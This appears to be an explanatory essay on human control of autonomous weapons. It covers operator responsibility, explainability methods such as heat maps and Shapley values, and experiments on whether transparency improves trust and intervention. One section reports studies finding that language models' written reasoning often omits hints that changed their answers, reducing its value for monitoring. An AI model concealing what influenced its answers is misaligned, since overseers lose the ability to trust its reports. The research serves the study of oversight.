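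Schwarz's argument is mostly conceptual, and parts of it apply to older methods of war. Staff officers have always decided what their general sees, and a map can mislead as a screen can. An interface that can worsen operators' judgment could presumably also improve it, for instance by making them look at the evidence against a label before they can confirm it. Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome some of the cognitive limits. Her best reply is that AI software needs frequent updates, so operators' understanding of it may be out of date by the time they acquire it. Schwarz doubts that people can have morally adequate control over these weapons, but still thinks "meaningful human control" is useful in law for securing a minimum of human involvement.

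### The person who takes the blame

An operator who has formal authority to stop a weapon but little real influence over it may be held responsible for its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it.

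In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) uses the idea to add "cooked" apples to the armed forces' existing categories of misconduct: "bad apples", who knowingly break the rules, and "mad apples", who have lost the capacity to follow them. Cooked apples are sane, well-meaning soldiers whose place in a complex system has deprived them of awareness and of any ability to act on it. She holds that they aren't responsible for the outcome, even though they were nominally in charge.

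The British inquiry into the Tornado only partly fits this picture. It identified a mistake by the battery as the "immediate cause", but it also said that the crew had followed their rules, and it named the classification criteria and the aircraft's own failed equipment. An inquiry with access to the design and the orders can therefore avoid making the nearest human a crumple zone. Elish's point is about blame and doesn't prove that a veto never works, but it is a reason to be suspicious when an organisation offers the veto as proof of control without testing whether anybody can use it.

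### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to put a number on the gap between formal duty and real influence. They separate role responsibility, meaning the duties an organisation assigns to the operator, from causal responsibility, meaning her actual contribution to what happens. Their measure concerns the causal kind. For a weapon whose software labels an object and whose operator then decides whether to engage it, the formula is:

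**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)**

Y is the software's recommendation, and Z is the outcome (engage or don't engage). H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The model attributes this remaining uncertainty to the human. A score of 0 means that the recommendation determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means that learning the recommendation doesn't reduce the observer's uncertainty at all.

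Suppose the software recommends "engage" and "don't engage" equally often, which makes H(Z) 1 bit for the operators considered here. An operator who always follows the recommendation leaves no uncertainty, so she scores 0. If she departs from it at random 10 percent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is:

−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1) − (0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her score rises to about 0.47, though she has used no judgment. The next table adds the assumption that each recommendation is correct 95 percent of the time.

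| What the operator does | Score | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 | 5% |
| Departs only when the software is wrong | 0.29 | 0% |
| Departs at random 10% of the time | 0.47 | 14% |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 95% |

The ideal operator scores lower than the one who departs from the software at random, and the one who tosses a coin scores highest. The score measures how much the outcome varies independently of the software, but not whether that variation improves it. An army that set a minimum score for its operators could meet it by making them less careful.

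That would be a misuse, because Douer and Meyer offer the measure as an aid to design and don't claim that a higher score is better. In their application, the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the software is and has an independent source of information, but even she contributes little if the software is much better than she is. In their numerical example, her score falls below 20 percent once the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero once the software is more than three times as good. If the two are equally good, she scores 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor. A designer could therefore raise her score by making the software worse.

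The score also rises when the operator and the designers have different priorities. With software three times as good as the operator, her score is under 10 percent if their priorities are similar and 40 to 50 percent if they differ greatly. For example, she might care much more than the designers did about avoiding civilian deaths, and refuse attacks that the software recommends. This seems closer to what people hope for from a human in the loop than better eyesight, and it suggests that an operator can be worth having even when she is less accurate than the software.

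Douer and Meyer conclude that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, because the human's share of the outcome is often low even when she performs major functions. Their model supports this under the conditions it assumes, including stable behaviour over time and unlimited time for decisions. Because the model leaves out time, it gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack as to one who can only veto it. In practice, an operator who hesitates prevents the attack if her approval is required, but allows it if she can only veto.

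### Moving control away from the button

If a veto during the attack often adds so little, it may be better to look for human control elsewhere. Many American officials and scholars look for it before launch. Horowitz argues that the language of "loops" implies continuous supervision that even existing missiles don't have. He imagines a pilot launching a missile where radio links don't work. The missile searches for a target with an AI vision algorithm, and nobody can overrule it. But a commander has authorised the use of force and the pilot has decided to fire, so Horowitz thinks two people have exercised judgment and can answer for it. With the Phalanx gun, which defends ships, the commander exercises judgment by permitting its use, and the operator does so by switching to automatic mode when there are too many threats to handle by hand.

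Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons without weakening human accountability. He can imagine uncrewed aircraft that hunt enemy bombers on a commander's orders, but expects that an autonomous tank would need a lot of oversight and a narrower mission. So the judgment he has in mind depends on knowing what the weapon will encounter.

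Trabucco goes back further, to the weapon's design. In her fictional story, a drone warns its operators that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six civilians. The public then debates whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco thinks this is the wrong question, because developers had earlier set the bounds of the drone's behaviour, and a planner had authorised strikes in remote areas. The story supports her view, since somebody must have designed a system that could strike without a reply, and that choice affected the outcome more than anything the operator could do in fifteen seconds.

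She also criticises the three requirements that the organisation Article 36 set out in 2013. She says the law already requires adequate information about an attack, and accountability afterwards doesn't change how the weapon behaves. A positive human action to start each attack would count as control, but would lose the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Control across the life cycle keeps that speed, but it is hard to say how much control is enough. Trabucco asks whether a developer's decisions amount to meaningful control but doesn't answer, and she declines to claim that all the stages together amount to it. Each group may assume that another has supplied the control.

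"Meaningful human command" is an attempt to make a specific person responsible for the earlier decisions. Devitt models it on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" stating what an autonomous system may do when it acts too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to supervise it attentively. To prepare, the commander would work through simulations that slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, or speed up an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks, so that she could make her decisions at a human pace. She would then be responsible for what followed. Devitt acknowledges that, after more than forty years of medical experience with care directives, much evidence suggests that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients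 didn't foresee. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, since people can restrict what they do, but the enemy will be trying to create situations that the directive doesn't cover.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for something looser. In mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. They would extend this practice to machines. In their view, "meaningful human control" assumes a kind of micro-management that gives up the advantages of autonomy and fails when an enemy cuts the radio link. Under their proposal, responsibility would rest on the unit's established chain of command rather than on one person's ability to intervene.

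Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to notify her if a detour will add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when she finds out. They present this as mission command working properly.

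It probably is for an ambulance, because the soldier might have died if the vehicle had stopped to wait for an answer. For a weapon, stopping is usually the safer choice, and a munition that exceeded its limits because it couldn't reach its commander would violate the Pentagon's 2023 directive. Hepworth and colleagues also say that their approach tries to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than to predict what it will do, which may be impossible. That is hard to reconcile with the legal requirement that a commander foresee the harm an attack may cause. Human subordinates can surprise their commander too, but they have legal duties of their own, and a court can try them.

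### The case for deciding on each attack

People who insist on control over each attack grant that judgment at the planning stage can be enough when planners already know the target and where it is. They object to relying on it for weapons that search for targets. The Israeli Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. In that time the enemy might move a mobile radar next to a school or a hospital, and even a commander's careful judgment at launch would have been about a different situation. The attacking state would still have a duty to take care to spare the people there, but it would have given up the means of doing so.

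This argument is stronger against a nine-hour search than against Horowitz's missile, which finds its target or misses shortly after launch. Supporters of control over each attack accept this difference. They would allow a weapon to act without further human involvement if the limits on time and area were tight enough that its choice of target could still reasonably count as a person's decision. A salvo of missiles that divides up a particular line of tanks would qualify because a person has chosen the tanks, but a missile that searches a large area for any suitable vehicle probably would not.

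Armed forces have sometimes set a similar limit, as Britain did with its Brimstone missile. An early version could only work autonomously, searching an area for targets after launch. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. A supporter of Horowitz's view could say that this was a precaution for one crowded battlefield, not a principle for all of them. Still, the demand for a human choice came from a user of the weapon as well as from its critics.

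Trabucco objects that human approval wastes the speed of autonomy, but how much this matters depends on the target. When a missile is seconds from a ship, waiting for approval could be fatal, so the five-level proposal allows human control to be only a veto in that case. A minute's delay in attacking a parked column of lorries may do little harm. Supporters of human approval even count slowness as a benefit, because attacks at a human pace are less likely to set off a fast exchange between opposing machines that neither side intended.

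Schwarz's criticism is harder for them to answer, because a person who approves every attack can do so as mechanically as one who never uses her veto. They reply that approval counts only if the operator can judge the proposal on its merits. They ask for training in how the weapon is likely to fail, and for a display that shows her why the system proposes a particular target. On this view, an operator who has a full minute to decide and a working button but sees only the word "hostile" still lacks meaningful control.

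## What can a weapon show its operator about its reasoning?

The way a weapon's software works determines what the operator's screen could show besides the word "hostile." Software that follows written rules can display the rule it applied. Image-recognition software has learned from examples and contains no such rule, so engineers have to use separate methods to reconstruct its reasons, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

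### Rules and sensor readings

Suppose the air-defence battery labels an object a hostile missile if it flies faster than 280 metres per second, is descending, and doesn't answer a friendly identification signal. The screen could list the three conditions next to the measured values (310 metres per second, descending, no answer). This fully explains how the software got from its readings to its label, and it takes almost no extra computing. The operator can also see that the object is only slightly faster than the limit.

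The display doesn't show whether the readings are correct or why somebody chose 280. A friendly jet with a broken transponder could meet all three conditions. Similarly, a list of the Patriot's wide criteria would have helped the crew who shot down the British Tornado only if they had known that friendly aircraft could also meet them.

Crews can learn rules like these before a battle. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) reports that on ships with the American Aegis system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares for each deployment "packages" of automated behaviour that the captain can then activate. But rules don't suit every task. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, notes that "white box" models, whose results are easier to explain, are far less powerful than opaque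 ones.

### A confidence score

Now suppose the loitering munition carries a synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather. It finds a vehicle in a field, and a neural network has to choose between "tank", "lorry" and "bulldozer". The network gives them raw scores of 10, 8 and 6. A standard formula called softmax turns these into percentages:

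**confidence in a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) for all classes**

The result is 86.7 percent for the tank, 11.7 for the lorry and 1.6 for the bulldozer, and the operator's screen shows "tank, 87%".

She may read this as an 87 percent chance that the vehicle is a tank. That reading is justified only if labels with this score were right about 87 percent of the time in trials under similar conditions. The formula also divides 100 percent among the classes the network has learned. If the vehicle were a bus, the network would still label it a tank, a lorry or a bulldozer, perhaps with a high score.

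*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a November preprint, found a similar problem with viewing angles. When the network had no training images within 45 degrees of the test angle for any type of vehicle, it recognised 22.4 percent of the vehicles. When only a few types lacked images from the test angle, it recognised 9.0 percent of the vehicles of those types, and mostly mistook them for types it had seen from that angle.

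Puscas happens to use the same figure to criticise such displays, asking whether an 87 percent probability that a target is legitimate is enough to attack, and what the other 13 percent means. A fuller display could show what makes up the 13 percent. In the example, nearly all of it goes to "lorry", which might be a civilian vehicle, and an operator would probably want to know that. But the network's scores can't settle whether 87 percent is enough, because that depends on the law and the situation.

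### Heat maps and local approximations

A heat map marks the parts of the image that most influenced the label. One common method, Grad-CAM, starts from a late layer of the network, which holds coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For each value in a grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the raw score for "tank" would rise if that value rose slightly, and it uses the average of these results as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and stretches the result over the image. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) notes that Grad-CAM, unlike an earlier method, requires no change to the network's architecture.

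The heat map is coarse. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a study of software that recognises hand signs, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps could not separate one finger from the next. A distant vehicle might fill only a few cells. A heat map also shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the turret is marked red, the network may have responded to its shape, or only to a bright reflection.

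Another method, LIME, uses a simple formula to approximate the network's behaviour around one image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes how LIME divides the image into patches (up to 150 in that study), hides different combinations of them and records how the network's output changes. LIME then fits the formula to these results, which gives each patch a weight, and reports the patches with the largest weights as important.

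The operator then has an explanation of the simple formula, not of the network. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* points out that LIME's maps are meaningful only if the formula and the network give similar outputs, so it measured the fit for every image. The fit may be poor if, for example, the network responds to a gun barrel only when it also detects tracks, since a sum of separate weights can't represent that. LIME can also explain the same output differently when it is run again. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) found such variation in both LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP.

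Engineers can also generate a counterfactual, a small change to the image that would have changed the label. If removing the barrel changes the label from "tank" to "lorry", the operator knows to check the camera picture for a barrel. But other changes might have had the same effect, and the display may show only one.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, and faithful if it reflects what caused the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation of an image label as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influenced the output, and no others. Suppose a network labels an image as a tank but relied on the grass to do so. A faithful heat map would highlight the grass, even though that would look wrong to a person. A map that highlighted the turret would be plausible but unfaithful.

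Networks that recognise vehicles in radar images often use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. Researchers have long tested them on MSTAR, a public set of 1990s images of ten military vehicles. Shaya trained a network that labelled 99.1 percent of the test images correctly. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in both the training and the test images, the network still scored 73.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With only the vehicle visible, it scored 98.5 percent.

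Because Shaya retrained the network from scratch on each kind of image, this proves that the background gives away the answer, but not that the network that scored 99.1 percent used it. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined more directly whether networks use the background. The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology, calculated how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground around it each contributed to the raw score. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players. This involves revealing the regions one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each region adds.

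For the munition's image, suppose the raw score for "tank" depends on the visible regions as follows:

| Visible regions | Raw score for "tank" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Vehicle | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Ground | 3 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 6 |
| Vehicle and ground | 8 |
| Shadow and ground | 5 |
| All three | 10 |

There are six possible orders. The ground adds 3 in the two orders where it comes first and 4 in the other four, an average of about 3.7. The vehicle's average is about 4.7 and the shadow's about 1.7. The ground therefore accounts for 37 percent of the final score.

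In the eight networks that Li and colleagues tested, the ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's. All eight still labelled more than 92 percent of the test images correctly. An operator would not have learned how large the ground's share was from the accuracy figure or a confidence score.

Relying on the background can do harm when the surroundings change. Shaya also used a newer and larger set of images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8 percent on other images from those scenes but 22.8 percent in new ones. A network that saw only the vehicles scored 30.8 percent in the new scenes, so the background had misled the first network. But most of the loss remained even with the background removed, so a heat map that correctly showed the network using the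 background would have revealed only part of the problem.

### Testing the explanations

Researchers test whether a heat map is faithful by changing the image or the network, because looking at the map can't establish this. In a deletion test, they remove pixels in the map's order of importance. If the map is faithful, the score for "tank" should fall faster than when they remove pixels at random. In an insertion test, they start with a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order to see how quickly the score recovers. In a randomisation test, they scramble what the network has learned, and if the map still neatly outlines the vehicle, it was only tracing edges.

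Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* because its maps became nearly uniform. The study also compared it with a variant, Grad-CAM++, whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The researchers concluded that the broader maps described the network more accurately because it used evidence from the whole hand, though someone choosing by eye might well have preferred the neater ones.

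Other methods have done badly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes earlier research in which some maps failed to respond to changes in the network's learned parameters, and several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. It also cites evidence that imperceptible changes to an image can alter the map. An enemy who used such changes against a weapon might fool the software and also give the operator a convincing reason to trust the result.

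The tests also have weaknesses. Blanking out part of an image produces a picture unlike those the network was trained on, which may itself lower the score. In an earlier experiment that Shaya describes, removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, and masking the vehicle cut it to 27 percent. The unfamiliar images may account for part of both drops. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, found that some methods seem faithful when researchers remove the most important pixels first but not when they remove the least important first. A contractor could therefore choose a test that makes its method look good unless the buyer specifies one.

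Heat maps are still useful to engineers, who can examine thousands of them and test any pattern they find. Shaya cites a study that used Grad-CAM to find that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on the ground to identify six of the ten MSTAR vehicles. An operator sees only the map for the vehicle in question and has no time to run tests.

### Written reasoning in language models

A large language model can write out reasoning steps in prose before it answers, which is much easier to read than a heat map. In armed forces, this matters mainly for planning and targeting-support software, where a person may have time to read. For example, an intelligence officer might read that a model recommended a building as a target because lorries arrived there every night. The officer still has to ask whether the lorries affected the recommendation.

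In 2025, Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. If a model switched to the answer a hint favoured, the hint had presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

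Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models.

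DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this experiment, nearly twice the figure Anthropic reported for it. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he counted acknowledgements more generously, and that the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. Both studies found that written reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer, but neither supports a precise estimate of how often.

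The rate also depended on the kind of hint. When the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, the reasoning acknowledged it only 35.5 percent of the time. Targeting staff who gave a model its own previous assessment of a building might therefore get the same conclusion back, with reasoning that appears to be new.

In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. An interface that showed the officer only the final answer would hide most of the disclosures.

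These rates come from exam questions with planted hints and might be quite different in military work. Incomplete reasoning can still help a supervisor notice that something is wrong, as other researchers have argued. But this doesn't necessarily get easier with newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra.

### Three levels of transparency

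The methods described so far start from what engineers can extract from the software. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory started instead from what an operator needs to know. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation: they perceive its elements, understand what these mean together and project what will happen next. The resulting model sorts the information about a machine into three levels. Applied to the imagined battery, it might look like this:

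| Level | What the display covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Automatic mode, launch at track 14 in 20 seconds |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints the system considered | Speed and course match a missile, no friendly reply |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Interception over the north of the town, height reading uncertain |

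An operator doesn't always need all three. Chen and colleagues write that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may give the operator enough information to decide. This goes against the view that control always requires the machine's reasons, but the projection depends on the target being labelled correctly. If track 14 is an airliner mislabelled as a missile, the screen may still project that a missile will be destroyed.

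Reasons are particularly useful when the operator has information that the software lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of a system that shows the three constraints behind its plan. An operator who has read the intelligence reports may realise that one of them doesn't matter and tell the system to ignore it. The displays can be compact. For a robot that carries an infantry squad's supplies, the researchers used icons to show its plan, its main reason and the projected outcome, with a halo around some icons to mark uncertainty.

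Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency in itself to raise trust, because an operator should trust a system less if its display reveals that it is unreliable. They expect the extra information to increase the operator's workload, but designers can partly offset this by combining the information in simpler graphics.

The model specifies what a display should cover but doesn't guarantee that the contents are faithful. A battery that follows written rules can fill level 2 accurately, but a munition with an image classifier could fill it with an inaccurate heat map that looks just as authoritative.

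### Explanations on a weapon's screen

Puscas distinguishes explanations of what a machine did from displays of what it is doing now. She considers live displays arguably more valuable in military operations. Explanations can improve reviews afterwards, when there is time, and help operators understand the system better before they next use it. Feldman and colleagues expect future weapons to act so fast that people will be able to analyse most of their uses of force only in hindsight, so they want every weapon to record which inputs led to which actions.

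Puscas doubts that current explanation methods would suit operators in combat. She writes that most of them make sense mainly to machine-learning experts. They can overwhelm people with detail or reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, and two users may interpret the same explanation differently. Explanations can also persuade operators to accept a label they should check, and reading them adds work when operators are busiest. Researchers haven't settled what a good explanation should contain or how to measure its quality. Experiments can test whether explanations help people in practice.

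Transparency may also harm the operator. Puscas warns that if a weapon were fully transparent and explainable, the whole blame for a mistake could fall on the person who had the reasons in front of her. An operator with eight seconds to read a heat map would then be even worse off than one in the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes, because an inquiry could conclude that she had seen everything she needed on the screen.

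Puscas still prefers transparent systems to opaque ones, but wants much more research on which information suits which kind of operation. Feldman and colleagues suggest a kind of information that avoids some of these difficulties. They suspect intelligent machines may never truly be able to explain their actions, but think machines should at least reveal the sources they learned a particular behaviour from. The munition could, for instance, display the training images that most resemble the vehicle it has found. If all the tanks in those images stood on grass and this vehicle is on concrete, the operator could see the difference without knowing anything about neural networks.

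## Do explanations improve trust and intervention?

An explanation on the operator's screen is useful only if it helps her act better, which means letting a launch go ahead when the software's label is right and stopping it when the label is wrong. Supporters of transparency usually expect explanations to do this and, separately, to make her trust the weapon. Researchers have tested both expectations, though mostly on tasks with much lower stakes than shooting at aircraft.

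### Trusting a weapon like a comrade

Heather Roff, who co-wrote the 2016 list of elements of human control, and David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, make a philosophical case for linking trust to understanding. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they ask when soldiers can trust autonomous weapons in the ways that battle requires. They distinguish two types of trust. One depends only on how predictable and reliable something is, so people can have it in a bridge or a rifle. The other is the trust people have in each other, which depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. A soldier can't list everything a comrade might do during a retreat, but she trusts him because she knows what he cares about and how he tends to behave when a plan fails.

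Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough for the simpler type of trust, because war is complex and keeps changing. Soldiers therefore need the deeper type. But the way armed forces now buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no chance to develop it.

How many weapons this covers depends on what counts as autonomous. Roff and Danks mean machines that recognise changes in context and make plans that go beyond a local goal, which they think probably belong to the near future. The air-defence battery makes no such plans, so the simpler type of trust may be enough for it. A swarm that could hold back an attack to draw out the defenders would be a better example of the machines they describe, and it could plan this without learning during the battle.

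Even for the swarm, it isn't clear that the argument supports explanations on a screen. Soldiers learn a comrade's dispositions over months of training together, and seldom by asking for his reasons during a fight. A unit could perhaps get to know a weapon in the same way, by seeing in exercises what it does when decoys appear or its link fails. It is also doubtful that a weapon has values or beliefs. If these words stand for its programmed objectives and the data it relies on, understanding them mainly helps people predict what it will do in untested situations. The two types of trust would then differ less than they first seem to.

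### Why more trust isn't the aim

Engineers and psychologists who study automation usually have a more modest goal, which is calibrated trust, or trust that matches what the system can do. In an influential 2004 article, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little ignore it when it could help.

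Suppose the air-defence battery labels 99 of 100 objects correctly over a desert range but only 90 of 100 beside an airport. If the crew trusts it just as much after the move, they trust it too much, and a display that raised their trust further would do harm. Ideally, their trust would also vary between objects and be lower for anything near an airliner's usual route. So if a study finds that explanations raise trust, we can't tell whether that is good without knowing how well the software performs.

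It is more useful to measure what people do with right and wrong advice. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | Right advice she accepts | Wrong advice she overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps her tell right from wrong | 70 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 87 |
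| Explanation that mostly makes her agree | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |

Both explanations increase the number of correct decisions, but with the one that mostly makes the operator agree with the software, she catches 8 of the software's mistakes instead of 14. If those mistakes are airliners labelled as missiles, the extra correct decisions don't make up for the mistakes she no longer catches. The explanation would still look like an improvement in an experiment that reported only overall accuracy.

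### Simulated missions

The evidence most favourable to transparency comes from simulations of unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of these vehicles through a computer. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, which followed the model of Chen and colleagues. The first level showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added its projections. At every level, the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because it didn't account for outside information such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

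As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. The agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency, so the extra trust can't have reflected a better agent, though participants may have felt more able to judge when to use it. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust also rose with transparency, but adding information about the agent's uncertainty didn't raise it further. This is reassuring, because uncertainty is a reason for caution.

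The 2016 experiment was well suited to explanations because the agent's mistakes came from facts that it had missed but participants could know. If the agent chose a plan because it was the fastest, a participant who knew that the commander cared more about stealth could see the problem at once. The operator of an air-defence battery may not know anything that the system has missed. In 2003, a clear explanation of the Patriot system's reasons might only have made its crew more certain that the British jet was a missile.

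Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency, just over half of them military. The results depended on what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Experiments | Performance with more transparency | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the software's proposals | 6 | Better use of right and wrong proposals in three, no effect in one | No change |
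| Supervise, and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower |
| Only watch | 6 | Little evidence | Mixed |

No experiment found that transparency made decisions less accurate, but its effect on response time varied. Among the experiments on proposals, participants took longer with transparency in one, less time in two, and about the same time in another.

The work in the review most relevant to the battery's operator is a set of three experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators. In two of them, Skraaning and Jamieson showed the activity of automatic equipment next to the relevant component on the operators' normal displays, along with other visual and spoken information. The operators responded faster to faults and found the task less complex. In the third, software ran a whole plant start-up, and extra screens showed what it was doing. The operators became worse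 at noticing when the process went off course. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't watch the plant and the software at the same time, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. Designers of the battery might therefore do better to put a short reason beside the track it concerns than to fill a second screen with explanations.

These operators were experts, but 12 of the 17 experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and some papers gave few statistics, so van de Merwe and colleagues couldn't combine the results into one estimate.

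Research from 2025 mostly confirms that transparency can improve accuracy. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an experiment in which Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues at the University of Western Australia gave 73 undergraduates 150 simulated missions. Participants had to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles and could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. They used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose the level of transparency did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting. Roff and Moyes propose that users should be able to question a weapon "if necessary", but this result suggests that offering explanations on request may bring no further benefit.

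A related study, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, separated the software's recommendation from the additional information that came with it. The researchers expected the information to help most when there was no recommendation, because people would then have to think for themselves. Participants did seem to study it more closely in that case, but it improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation. If the same holds for weapons, an army wouldn't improve its operators' decisions by hiding the word "hostile" and showing them only the evidence so that they form their own view.

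### When explanations encourage agreement

The same line of research has found the problem shown in the last row of the invented table. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft write in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that transparency can make people more accurate but can also bias them towards agreeing with advice. They also found that showing people how confident the automation was in its advice didn't improve accuracy. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency typically helps, but that some researchers found no benefit, and that in one case the bias towards agreeing made people use the automation less accurately.

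A civilian study from 2021 is more discouraging. Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and answer law-school admission test questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. People who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

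Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with the help of a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. When the model was simple, seeing the calculation helped people anticipate its predictions. But participants who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This complicates the argument that control requires transparency, since people can evidently understand a machine better and still intervene less well.

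Explanations may have helped with the unmanned vehicles but not with the flat prices because an explanation helps when it points to something the person can check, though these experiments don't settle the question. Participants in the 2016 experiment could compare the agent's plan with the commander's intent, but someone who sees the formula for a flat's price still has to realise that this particular flat is odd. Research summarised in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) fits this idea. The most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. If so, "gun barrel detected" would be more useful than a heat map for the loitering munition, because the operator can look for the barrel in the camera picture.

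### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

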